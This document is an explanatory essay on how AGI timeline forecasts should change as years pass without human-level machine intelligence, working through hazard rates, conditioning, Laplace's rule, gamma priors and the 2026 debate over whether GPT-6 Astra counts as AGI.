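# Updating AI timeline forecasts on the fact that human-level machine intelligence has not yet arrived

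## The forecast, the hazard rate and the fact of non-arrival

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when machines will reach a stated level of ability, most often human level across all mental work. The field of AI has had that aim since it began, by the usual account at Dartmouth in 1956. Anyone who holds such a forecast has to decide whether the seventy years since then make arrival in the next decade more or less likely, and by how much.

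In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and receives one message a year. Each message gives figures for the effort going into AI research, such as the number of researchers and the computing power they use, and says that nobody has yet built human-level machine intelligence. The person hears nothing else, such as test scores, demonstrations or expert opinion. Davidson asks what probability this person should now give to human-level machine intelligence arriving by some later year.

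Davidson defines human-level machine intelligence, or AGI (artificial general intelligence), as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Non-arrival is the bare fact that no such programs exist by a given date.

Davidson deliberately gives the isolated person far less information than an ordinary newspaper reader has. He wants to find out what it is reasonable to believe before weighing evidence on harder questions, such as how much progress researchers have already made towards AGI or which steps remain. The answer is a starting probability (a prior), which a better-informed person can adjust. This probability is a degree of belief and does not imply that chance decides each year whether AGI arrives.

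### Survival, hazard and conditioning

A timeline forecast is better stated as a probability distribution over the dates on which AGI might arrive than as a single date. The distribution may also include some probability that AGI never arrives. The same forecast can be written as a survival function, S(t), the probability that AGI has not arrived by time t. S(t) starts at 1 and falls as t passes the dates to which the forecast gives weight, and 1 − S(t) is the probability of arrival by t. If the forecaster allows for "never", the curve levels off above zero.

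The hazard rate, or yearly chance, is the probability of arrival in the next year given that AGI has not arrived before. For year n it is the probability that the forecast gave to that year, divided by the probability of getting to the start of it without AGI:

h(n) = [S(n − 1) − S(n)] / S(n − 1)

The survival function is the product of the yearly chances of non-arrival: S(n) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n)). In continuous time, the hazard rate is defined the same way, with a probability density in place of the probability for one year.

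The hazard rate for a year differs from the probability that a forecast first gave to that year, though the two are easy to confuse. MathPages' *Probabilities with Variable Failure Rates*, a note on reliability calculations, illustrates the difference with a six-sided die. Before anyone throws it, the chance that the first four will come up on the twentieth throw is about 0.5%, because a four will almost certainly have turned up sooner. But someone who has watched nineteen throws without a four should give the twentieth a one-in-six chance of being a four, the same as any other throw.

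To condition on non-arrival, a forecaster assigns zero probability to the dates that have passed and scales up the remaining probabilities until they again sum to one. If S(t) is the original forecast's probability that human-level machine intelligence has not arrived by time t, then the chance of arrival by a future time t, given none by now, is 1 − S(t)/S(now).

In a simple example, a forecast covers only five possible years and puts no weight on "never". Years 1 and 2 together hold 30% of the probability. If they pass without AGI, the forecaster removes that 30% and divides each remaining year's probability by 0.7.

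| Year | First forecast | S at the end of the year | Hazard rate | Forecast after years 1 and 2 pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 10% | 0 |
| 2 | 20% | 70% | 22% | 0 |
| 3 | 30% | 40% | 43% | 43% |
| 4 | 25% | 15% | 63% | 36% |
| 5 | 15% | 0 | 100% | 21% |

People use a forecast like this to answer at least three questions: how likely AGI is to arrive by a fixed date, how likely it is to arrive in the coming year, and when the probability of arrival reaches 50% (the median arrival date). Two years without arrival move the answers in different directions. The chance of arrival by the end of year 4 falls from 85% to 79%. The chance of arrival in the coming year rises from 10% (for year 1) to 43% (for year 3). The median moves from year 3 to year 4, but it is now two years away instead of three. A forecaster could therefore truthfully report that AGI had become less likely, or that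 it had become more likely, without having changed her mind. The 43% was already in the original forecast as the hazard rate for year 3, and conditioning on non-arrival did not change it.

With the die, by contrast, the chance of a four on the next throw stays at one in six however many throws miss. The chance of a four by the tenth throw falls from 84% before the first throw to 67% after four misses, only because fewer throws remain. Each miss also moves the median time of the first four one throw later.

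Published forecasts seldom answer all three questions. Davidson focuses on a fixed date, the end of 2036. The large survey of AI experts cited in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gives a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. Readers can't tell from these two figures alone whether the forecasts agree, because that depends on the rest of each probability distribution.

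### Whether AGI has already arrived

Conditioning on non-arrival makes sense only if human-level machine intelligence has not arrived, and since September 2026 some prominent people in the industry have said that it has. OpenAI began releasing its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people would later date the creation of AGI to about this time and perhaps to this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. He was less specific in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, guessing that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes.

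Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further and posted that AGI had arrived. He had said so twice before, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). In March he took AGI to mean the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but his September post did not mention that test. Nvidia sells the chips used to train Astra, so he is not a disinterested judge.

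The most striking evidence on their side comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. People can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, reports that Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when OpenAI's own software preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. In the second setup, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It is "not claiming that it is AGI" because the environments are small and closed, with fixed mechanics and goals, whereas the real world is open-ended.

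Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, accepted that the result was impressive but denied that it proved anything about AGI. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims for AI, had drawn up ten tasks with the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage for a bet at the end of 2024. On launch day he wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of them. Days later, in reply to Huang, he credited Astra with one or two of the ten, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Both counts are well below the eight that he and Brundage had set as strong evidence of generality.

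One of the ten tasks is to write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which very few humans can do. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a commentary by the consultancy Forrester, objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence, meaning ability well beyond the human level. This objection has some force against Marcus's standard of an educated adult. It has less against Davidson's standard, because "as well as any human" includes expert screenwriters.

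By Davidson's definition, human-level machine intelligence still seems not to have arrived. According to OpenAI figures reported by Business Standard, Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step office workflows, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. Those scores are hard to reconcile with "virtually any cognitive task", though we would need human results on the same tests to settle the matter. The definition's cost condition also suggests non-arrival. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, while Astra's 99.9% run cost roughly $19,000, enough at that rate for nearly 1,500 human attempts. However, benchmark runs are a poor guide to everyday prices, and these prices may fall quickly.

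Weaker definitions leave more room for argument. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable ...", which drops the requirement to perform nearly every task and the condition on cost. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang tied his statement to a particular definition or test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Their claims are therefore difficult to refute or to use as data.

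Later news has not settled whether human-level machine intelligence has arrived. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick used a deliberately narrow standard, asking whether Anthropic's newer model Claude Fable 5.2 was as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He answered "almost". In late November 2026, Inc. Russia reported that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, which implies that he does not think it has already arrived.

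An isolated observer therefore has to mean the same thing by "not yet" every year. The choice of definition can matter more than decades of waiting. In the survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task is 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which requires businesses to adopt the machines as well as researchers to build them, is 2116. Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain some of the disagreement between forecasters, but that much of it remains when everyone uses the same one. (Language models largely drafted their report, under human direction and checking.) A forecaster who counts seventy failures under Davidson's definition cannot apply the resulting probability to the Charter's definition, which might be met sooner.

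### Four ways to respond to another year without it

Suppose the observer settles on a definition and accepts the message. The situation is then like hearing someone throw a die behind a screen and call out, after each throw, only whether it came up four.

If the observer knows that the die is fair and has six sides, a miss uses up a throw, but the observer learns nothing about the next throw from it. This is keeping a known rate. The rate need not be constant. In the five-year example it rose each year, but the forecaster had set every year's rate in advance and simply moved on to the next one.

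More plausibly, the observer does not know how many sides the die has. Every miss then makes it a little more likely that the die has many sides, so the estimated chance of a four on the next throw goes down even though the die has not changed. Davidson starts from Laplace's rule of succession, the best-known formula for learning the rate in this way, and modifies it.

To learn a rate, the observer must first choose how likely a four seemed before any throw, how quickly to lower that estimate, when the throwing began and what counts as a throw. Davidson calls a full set of these choices an update rule. Someone who keeps to one rule is doing fixed-parameter updating. Their estimate of the yearly chance can still fall, because the rule includes how quickly to lower it.

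But the observer may be unsure of the rule. The thrower might make one throw a year, or might throw faster as computing power grows, so that the last ten years contain more throws than the first forty. The observer can use several rules at once and give each a weight. After every miss, the observer shifts weight towards the rules under which a miss was more likely, and also revises the estimate within each rule. Davidson calls the set of weights a hyperprior.

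Reweighting only moves belief among rules already on the list. A rule that starts with zero weight never gains any, however well it would have predicted the misses. After enough misses, the observer may suspect that the list itself was wrong, for instance because it compared AI with the wrong past technologies, and may add or remove rules. Doing so requires a new judgement about what AI resembles, which the formula for conditioning does not supply.

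## Removing the years that have passed from a fixed forecast

A forecaster who has fixed a probability for each year only needs to remove each year that passes without AGI and rescale the rest. Suppose she gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2100, including a 2% chance of arriving in the year that just ended. Removing the 2% leaves 48%, and dividing by the 98% that is still possible gives a 49.0% chance of AGI by 2100.

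If P is the chance of arrival by some later date, and q is the part of it that fell in the year just passed, the new chance is

(P − q) / (1 − q)

This is the earlier formula, 1 − S(2100)/S(now), with 1 − q in place of S(now) and 1 − P in place of S(2100).

The division raises every remaining possibility by the same factor. If 2040 was twice as likely as 2060 before the update, it is still twice as likely afterwards. The chance of "after 2100 or never" rises too, from 50% to 51.0%. How often she updates makes no difference. If ten years that together held 20% pass without arrival, her 50% chance of arrival by 2100 falls to 37.5%, whether she updates every January or once at the end of the decade.

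The size of the fall is q(1 − P)/(1 − q), so it depends on how confident she was initially. If she had given the past year a 2% probability, removing it lowers a 10% chance by 1.8 percentage points but a 95% chance by only 0.1 points. If she had given the year almost no probability, her forecast hardly changes when it passes.

### Why she cannot take the fall in advance

This forecaster should not move to 49.0% at the start of the year just because she already knows that she will probably end the year there.

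Conservation of expected evidence settles this. It requires today's probability to equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, each weighted by how likely she is to hold it. Lewis (2023) points out in *Rational predictions often update predictably* that the principle constrains only the average, so her probability need not be as likely to rise as to fall.

In the example, there is a 2% chance that AGI arrives during the year, in which case her probability goes to 100%. There is a 98% chance that it does not, and her probability goes to 49.0%. The average is

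0.02 × 100% + 0.98 × 49.0% = 50%

She will very probably lose one point, and she has a small chance of gaining fifty. If she moved to 49.0% in advance, she would be ignoring that chance. The expected loss and gain cancel for any P and q, because q × 1 + (1 − q) × (P − q)/(1 − q) equals P.

### The letter in the desk

In the earlier five-year example, the chance of AGI by a fixed date fell while the chance for the coming year rose. Falk, Lipson and Konold used a puzzle about a lost letter to show that people find this combination hard to accept (*The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, in *Subjective Probability*, 1994).

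You are looking for a letter. There is an 80% chance that your assistant put it in your desk, which has eight drawers, and if he did, it is equally likely to be in any of them. Each drawer therefore starts with a 10% chance. It is easiest to picture this as ten equally likely places, eight drawers and two places you cannot search. Each time you open a drawer and don't find the letter, you remove one place from the list.

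| Drawers found empty | Chance that the letter is in the desk | Chance that it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8/10 = 80% | 1/10 = 10% |
| 1 | 7/9 = 78% | 1/9 = 11% |
| 4 | 4/6 = 67% | 1/6 = 17% |
| 7 | 1/3 = 33% | 1/3 = 33% |

Suppose a desk has n drawers and the chance that the letter is in the desk starts at L. After i drawers have turned out to be empty, the chance that the letter is in the desk is L(n − i)/(n − iL), and the chance that it is in the next drawer is L/(n − iL). The two chances are equal when only one drawer is left.

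In a timeline forecast, the eight drawers represent years that together hold 80% of the probability, and the two other places represent "later or never". If the other 20% all belongs to "never", the forecast eventually has no median date, meaning no date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. After six years without AGI, the chance that it will ever come is exactly 50%, and after seven it is one in three.

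Falk and colleagues gave the desk puzzle, and an equivalent one about waiting for a late-night bus, to 61 university and high-school students. Some versions asked for numbers and others only for the direction of change. None of the students gave a correct set of numbers, and only 12 got both directions right. In about two-thirds of the answers, students kept one figure fixed, either the 80% for the desk or the 10% for each drawer. "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" one student wrote. When the researchers redrew the desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, a third of a new group solved it, but none of that group then solved the bus problem.

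The chance of finding the letter in the next drawer rises only because the searcher never reopens an empty one. Falk and colleagues also considered an absent-minded professor who forgets which drawers she has searched and picks one at random each time. After seven failures, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen to 61%, and the chance that her next pick finds it has fallen from 10% to 7.6%. It isn't obvious which searcher AI research resembles. If the field is working through a limited list of ideas, each failure makes the next idea more likely to be the right one. If it is making repeated attempts with an unknown chance of success, its search is more like the professor's. The hazard curve of a fixed forecast already implies an answer.

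### Four forecasts with the same median

How the median moves depends on that hazard curve. Suppose four people in 2006 all gave 2046 as their median date for AGI but spread their probability differently around it. By 2026 AGI has not arrived, so each of them removes the probability they gave to the years from 2006 to 2026 and rescales the rest.

The first forecaster uses a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve, with a standard deviation of 15 years. Her hazard rate starts close to zero and keeps rising, which fits the view that the field is working towards a roughly known finishing date.

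The second uses a lognormal distribution, a bell curve over the logarithm of the waiting time. It suits someone who thinks her estimate could be wrong by some multiple, so that half the expected wait is as plausible as double. With a spread (sigma) of 1, her hazard rate rises from zero to a peak of 2.1% a year around 2031, then slowly declines. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026), a study of how long facts in a database stay current, found that the lognormal fitted its data better than a common alternative and that most of the observed lifetimes lay in the declining part of the curve.

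The third uses an exponential distribution, which has a constant hazard rate. A median of 40 years requires a rate of ln 2/40, or 1.7% a year.

The fourth uses S(t) = 40/(40 + t), where t is the number of years since 2006. The hazard rate is 1/(40 + t), which falls from 2.5% in 2006 to 1.7% in 2026. Uncertainty about the true rate can make the hazard rate fall like this, as in models of learning from failure.

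To find a new median, each forecaster looks for the date at which survival is half of what it is now. For the lognormal the steps are:

1. The chance of no AGI by 2026 was S(20) = 1 − Φ(ln(20/40)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Since ln(20/40) is −0.693, this comes to 0.756.
2. Half of 0.756 is 0.378, so the new median is the time m at which S(m) = 0.378.
3. That requires Φ(ln(m/40)) = 0.622, which gives ln(m/40) = 0.311.
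4. So m = 40 × e^0.311 = 54.6 years after 2006, or about 2061.

| Forecast made in 2006 | Chance it gave to no AGI by 2026 | Hazard rate in 2006, 2026 and 2046 | Chance of AGI by 2046, as of 2026 | Median, as of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, SD 15 years | 91% | 0.1%, 1.2%, 5.3% | 45% | 2048 |
| Lognormal, sigma 1 | 76% | 0%, 2.1%, 2.0% | 34% | 2061 |
| Exponential | 71% | 1.7%, 1.7%, 1.7% | 29% | 2066 |
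| 40/(40 + t) | 67% | 2.5%, 1.7%, 1.3% | 25% | 2086 |

Four people who had the same median in 2006, and who have seen the same evidence since, now have medians almost forty years apart, though none of them has made a mistake. Their distributions already differed in 2006 in ways that the median doesn't show.

The width of a distribution matters as much as its family. A lognormal forecast with the same 2046 median but a sigma of 0.5 would have had its median move only to 2048, while with a sigma of 2 it would have moved to 2109. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that lasting disagreement among experts calls for a broad distribution over AI timelines. This may well be right, but a forecaster who spreads her probability over a long tail should expect her median to move much later if years pass without human-level machine intelligence.

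### How AGI can stay twenty years away

The speed of this movement is the drift of the median, which is the number of years the median date moves later for each calendar year that passes without AGI. If the drift is 0, the date stays fixed and gets one year closer each year. If it is 1, the date stays equally far off. If it is above 1, the date is further away at the end of each year than at the beginning.

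For a smooth forecast, the drift depends on only two hazard rates. Survival at the median date is by definition half of survival now. As time passes, survival now falls in proportion to the current hazard rate, and survival at the median date has to fall in the same proportion if it is to remain half. The median must therefore move along the curve at the speed

drift = hazard rate now / hazard rate at the median date

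So the median gets further away whenever the forecaster thinks AGI is more likely to arrive in the coming year than in the year of her median date, if it hasn't arrived before then. In 2026 the normal forecast has a drift of 0.2, because its hazard rate will be almost five times higher by the median date. The exponential forecast always has a drift of 1, and 40/(40 + t) always has a drift of 2. The lognormal forecast's drift began near 0, passed 1 around 2020 and is 1.1 in 2026, so its median got closer for more than a decade and has been getting further away since.

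The often-mocked prediction that AGI is "always twenty years away" is coherent if the forecast has a drift of 1. Someone who gives AGI a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year has a median wait of twenty years, and that median stays the same every year until AGI arrives. Such a forecast is "memoryless", like the throws of a fair die. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) notes in its summary of survival analysis that only a constant hazard rate has this property for every waiting time.

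A coherent forecast can still be a bad one. Someone who had made this forecast since 1966 would have given only a one-in-eight chance that human-level machine intelligence would still not have arrived sixty years later. That chance isn't small enough to refute the forecast, but anyone who had seriously considered a lower rate in 1966 would now have good reason to prefer it. The fixed forecast can't be updated in this way because it contains only one rate.

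Some forecasts recede even faster. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from other civilisations might last, shows that if a technology's expected remaining life grows in proportion to its age, lifetimes must follow a power law, a curve whose tail shrinks much more slowly than an exponential. The forecast 40/(40 + t) is closely related. If one counts its age from 1966, the median remaining wait always equals the age: 40 years in 2006 and 60 in 2026. The proportional rule holds here only for the median, because the tail shrinks so slowly that the mean wait is infinite.

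A forecast date that predictably gets later is also consistent with conservation of expected evidence. In the exponential forecast of 2006, the mean wait is about 58 years. There is a 98.3% chance that a year passes without AGI, which moves the mean arrival date one year later. There is a 1.7% chance that AGI arrives during that year, about 57 years earlier than the mean date. Weighted by their chances, the two changes cancel.

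Air traffic control offers an example where the shape of the distribution came from data. In the 1990s the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to predict when planes would take off, and its system received no information about a late plane except that it had not yet left. Each time a predicted take-off time passed, the system added five minutes. Shumsky (1998), in *Optimal Updating of Forecasts for the Timing of Future Events*, instead fitted a distribution with a long right tail to 2,551 delays from four days of bad weather in Atlanta. The median take-off was 33 minutes after the scheduled departure from the gate. For a plane still on the ground at 35 minutes, the updated median was 58 minutes, compared with 40 under the FAA's rule.

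In Shumsky's calculations, using the updated median in this way cut the expected penalty for forecast errors by about 6% and the number of updates per flight from 5.3 to 2.9. The overall advantage of his methods shrank as he made the distribution more symmetric, which fits the contrast between the normal forecast and the others. He had thousands of departures to fit his curve to, and a statistical test still rejected it. AGI forecasters have no past arrivals to fit, so they have to argue for the shape of their distribution.

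### Automatic updates between one forecast and the next

A probability entered on a forecasting platform in January is out of date by June, even if there has been no news. The statistician Jonas Moss, in *Updating on the passage of time and conditional prediction curves* (2022), proposes that forecasters submit a curve instead of a single number. The curve gives the probability they would hold at each later moment if they learned only that the event had not happened.

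One of his examples asks whether Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelensky would meet for peace talks before 2023. In mid-2022, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of no meeting at 80%. With a constant hazard rate, once half the remaining time has passed without a meeting, the chance of no meeting in the other half is 0.8 to the power of one half, or 89%. The chance of a meeting should therefore have fallen from 20% to about 11% by the end of September through the passage of time alone.

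A constant rate does not suit every question. Moss also considers whether India would have 200 nuclear warheads by the end of 2023, when the latest estimate he had was 160. A country has to build the 161st warhead before the 200th, so the hazard rate should rise over time. If the chance was 5% at the start of 2023, it would fall to 2.5% by the middle of the year under a constant rate, but only to 4.4% under a rate that grows with the square of time, because most of the risk would fall late in the year.

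Moss suspects that a constant rate may be good enough for most purposes. He built an elaborate curve for whether Putin would stay in power until August 2030, with separate terms for death and coups, and it was almost identical to the constant-rate curve. This similarity does not carry over to AGI medians. When a question has a deadline, both curves start at the same probability and must reach certainty at the deadline, which limits how much they can differ in between. An open-ended forecast has no deadline to limit the difference, and the four forecasts from 2006 ended up decades apart. Moss adds that when a question asks which of two events will come first, such as whether Alexei Navalny would lead Russia before he died, the probability can rise or fall while neither has happened.

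Nuño Sempere compares three simpler methods in *Adjusting probabilities for the passage of time, using Squiggle* (Squiggle is a programming language for working with probabilities). The first, which he calls naive decay, assumes that an event that hasn't happened yet has the same chance of happening each month. If it had a 90% chance of happening within a year and doesn't happen in the first six months, it has a 68% chance of happening in the next six.

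His second method starts from a range. A forecaster who would accept anything between 66% and 95% lets both ends decay, which gives a range of 42% to 78% after six months. Sempere calls this method "totally unprincipled" but says it works well in practice, a claim he doesn't test. The range shows how uncertain the starting figure was, but the method doesn't use the months in which the event did not happen to judge which end was nearer the truth.

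The third method uses Laplace's rule of succession to lower the monthly chance of an event as months pass without it. Sempere applies it to whether the Venezuelan government would arrest the opposition leader Juan Guaidó during 2020. The rule puts the monthly chance at 1 in 14 at the start of 2020, a year after his last arrest, and at 1 in 20 after six more months without one. In Sempere's calculation, the chance of an arrest before the end of the year falls from 59% to 26%. Naive decay would have lowered it only to 36%, because it keeps the monthly chance at 1 in 14.

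Sempere's code applies the current monthly estimate to all the remaining months, although under Laplace's rule the estimate would keep falling as those months passed. Correcting for this lowers the starting chance from 59% to 48%. He also chose to count from just after the last arrest because this gave a more reasonable starting probability, so the result depends partly on his own judgement. The forecasts on the platform Good Judgment Open fell more slowly than the rule implied, and in jumps. A single question is not enough to tell whether the forecasters lowered their estimates too slowly or the rule lowered them too quickly.

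### Steady trends and slow forecasters

People often suspect that forecasters update too slowly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, once complained that others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions", and contrasted them with a sane person, whose beliefs would change at random. Lewis replies that a rational forecast often moves in a predictable direction. His simplest example is a question with a deadline, where the chance that the event happens in time usually shrinks a little each day and occasionally jumps.

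Lewis argues the pattern is common even when time itself has no effect. Suppose in January 2022 you gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of being re-elected president of France that spring. Since he is the favourite, the next piece of news will probably favour him too. Lewis supposes good news would raise your forecast to 63% and bad news, being more surprising, would lower it to 54%. For those moves to average out at 60%, good news must be twice as likely as bad. Your forecast is therefore more likely to rise than fall, and a run of small rises would not show that you were too timid at the start.

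Lewis accepts that sluggishness also produces steady trends, and that forecasts on one question cannot show which explanation is right. He recommends testing calibration over many questions by checking whether events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, both for first forecasts and for later revisions. Nobody can run this test on the arrival of AGI, which will happen at most once. The best available substitute is a forecaster's record on other questions, but a good record on elections may not carry over to a forecast that spans decades.

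Under a fixed forecast, the passage of time without AGI can alone lower the chance of arrival by a given date but never raise it, and can push the median later but never earlier. A forecaster whose published median moves earlier during a year without AGI must therefore have used other evidence or changed the forecast itself.

When a forecaster's median moves later, the direction of the change isn't enough to tell whether she has done more than remove the years that have passed. That also depends on the shape of her original forecast. For example, her median might have moved from 2046 in 2006 to 2061 in 2026. If her original forecast was the lognormal one, the passage of time may explain the whole shift. If it was the normal one, the passage of time explains only two of the fifteen years, and the other thirteen need another explanation.

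## Learning the yearly chance from years without success

A forecaster who only removes the years that have passed never changes her mind about the hazard rates she started with. To learn from the years without success, she needs at least two candidate rates. Suppose she believes that AGI has the same chance of arriving every year, but doesn't know whether that chance is 10% or 1%. At 10% a year, the probability of seventy years without AGI was 0.9^70, or 0.06%. At 1% a year, it was 0.99^70, or 49%. The second probability is about 790 times the first, so by Bayes' rule the odds on the 1% rate rise by that factor. Even if she had begun 99% sure of the 10% rate, she would now be 89% sure of the 1% rate.

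Now suppose her two candidates for the yearly chance were 1% and 0.1%. The probability of seventy years without AGI is 93% at the lower rate and 49% at the higher one, a ratio of about 1.9. If she began by considering the two rates equally likely, she would now be 65% sure of the lower one. She would need about 740 years without AGI to distinguish these rates as sharply as the first pair.

At a small yearly rate r, the probability of T years without arrival is about e^(−rT), which is close to 1 for any rate far below 1/T. After seventy years, 1/T is about 1.4%. The record is therefore strong evidence against yearly rates of 5% or 10%, but it hardly distinguishes a rate of one in a thousand from one in a million. The estimate depends heavily on how much weight very low rates had before any years without success were counted, and models of learning from failure differ mostly in that weight.

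### Laplace's rule of succession

In the early nineteenth century Pierre-Simon Laplace considered an urn holding an unknown mixture of black and white balls. Someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back, and every ball so far has been white. To find the chance that the next one is black, Laplace assumed that every proportion of black balls, from none to all, was equally likely before the first draw.

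For AGI, each year is a draw, a black ball is success, and p is the unknown yearly chance:

1. Before any trial, p has a uniform density of 1 between 0 and 1.
2. The probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Multiplying the prior by this, and rescaling so that the total is 1, gives the new density (n + 1)(1 − p)^n.
3. The chance of success on the next trial is the average of p under this density, which works out at 1/(n + 2).

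Davidson counts 64 failed years since 1956, so the rule gives AGI a 1/66, or 1.5%, chance in the next year. To get the chance of no AGI over a longer period, one multiplies the yearly chances of failure, each computed as if the previous years had also failed, so the product is 65/66 × 66/67 and so on. Most of the terms cancel, and the chance of m more failures after n is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). For the sixteen years from 2021 through 2036, the chance of no AGI is 65/81, which leaves a 20% chance of AGI. If there are seventy failures by the end of 2026, the rule gives a 1.4% chance of AGI in the next year and 12% by the end of 2036.

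Davidson uses the 20% figure only as a starting point, because he thinks Laplace's rule has serious faults. With no failures yet, 1/(n + 2) is one half, so someone applying the rule in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten. Almost nobody who knows how long ambitious research projects take would accept those odds. The early optimism also affects later estimates, because the rule treats the record of failures as the only reason to doubt that AGI will come next year. A sensible person in 1956 already had other reasons to expect a long wait.

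He also objects that the length of a trial is arbitrary. Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success whether it lasts a month or two years, so shorter trials make early success more likely.

| Length of a trial | Chance of AGI in the first ten years | Chance of no AGI in the first 64 years | Chance of AGI in the next 16 years, if there has been none |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 99% | 0.1% | 20% |
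| One year | 91% | 1.5% | 20% |
| Two years | 83% | 3% | 20% |

By 2020 the choice of trial hardly affects the forecast, as the last column shows. This agreement isn't very reassuring, because all three priors implied at least a 97% chance that AGI would have arrived by then. A forecaster whose prior was that wrong has reason to reconsider it as well as update it. Davidson does so by choosing a much lower first-trial probability, based on the record of comparable technologies.

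### Priors that lean towards low rates

A beta distribution lets the forecaster favour low rates without giving up the simple arithmetic. Its density is proportional to p^(v − 1) × (1 − p)^(w − 1), and the two inputs act like imaginary past trials, v successes and w failures, which the forecaster adds to the real ones. After n real failures, the chance of success on the next trial is v/(v + w + n). If the first-trial probability is 1/N, this is the same as

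1 / (N + n/v)

Here v is the number of virtual successes. Laplace's rule has N = 2 and v = 1. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way to express ignorance, has N = 2 and v = 0.5, so its estimate falls faster. After 64 failures, its estimate of the chance of success in the next year is 1/130, about half of Laplace's.

The formula also shows why a forecaster who starts out pessimistic learns less from each failure. With one virtual success, it takes 100 failures to lower an estimate from 1/100 to 1/200, and another 200 to lower it to 1/400.

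In continuous time there are no trials to count, and a gamma distribution does the same job. Give the unknown rate λ a prior density proportional to λ^(a − 1) × e^(−bλ), which has mean a/b. The probability of t years without arrival is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two gives a density proportional to λ^(a − 1) × e^(−(b + t)λ), which is again a gamma distribution, with b + t in place of b. The estimated hazard rate is therefore

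h(t) = a / (b + t)

and the survival function is S(t) = (b/(b + t))^a. *Survival Times and Probabilities*, a note on how long a web service is likely to last, works through the case a = 1 and observes that the prior has the same effect as b extra years of survival already seen. The forecast 40/(40 + t) from the previous section is this model with a = 1 and b = 40.

In a gamma model, the parameter a acts as the number of virtual successes. The four forecasters below all started with a best estimate of 1% for the yearly rate, but differed in how sure they were of it.

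| Prior on the yearly rate | Standard deviation at the start | Estimate after 70 years without AGI |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5, b = 50 | 1.4 points | 0.42% |
| a = 1, b = 100 | 1 point | 0.59% |
| a = 10, b = 1,000 | 0.3 points | 0.93% |
| Rate known to be 1% | 0 | 1% |

The same seventy years more than halve the first forecaster's estimate and leave the last one's where it was.

### Why an unknown constant rate gives a falling hazard

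Whenever the true rate is constant but unknown, the estimated hazard rate falls at a speed equal to the remaining variance in the forecaster's beliefs about the true rate. This holds for other distributions as well as the gamma.

The proof takes three lines. Write E for an average over the prior on λ. The chance of no arrival by time t is the average of the chances under each rate:

S(t) = E[e^(−λt)]

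The hazard rate is the speed at which S falls, divided by S:

h(t) = E[λe^(−λt)] / E[e^(−λt)]

This is an average of λ in which each rate counts in proportion to the probability that it would have produced no arrival so far. In other words, it is the forecaster's current mean for the rate. Differentiating it with the quotient rule gives

h′(t) = −E[λ²e^(−λt)] / E[e^(−λt)] + h(t)²

The first term is minus the current mean of λ², and the second is the square of the current mean of λ, so their sum is minus the current variance of λ.

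A variance can't be negative, so the estimate never rises, and it stays constant only if the forecaster is certain of the rate. The formula also explains why the estimate falls faster for one pair of candidate rates than for the other. With equal weights on 10% and 1%, the estimate starts at 5.5% and the variance is 0.045², so the estimate initially falls by 0.2 percentage points a year. For equally weighted rates of 1% and 0.1%, the variance is a hundred times smaller, so the estimate falls a hundred times more slowly.

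The estimate also cannot fall below the lowest rate that the forecaster considers possible. *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) cites the established result that the combined rate of a mixture of two constant failure rates declines towards the lower of the two. If a forecaster is certain that AGI has at least a 0.5% chance of arriving each year, her estimate will therefore level off near 0.5%, however long she waits. If she gives any weight to AGI never arriving, her estimate can approach zero.

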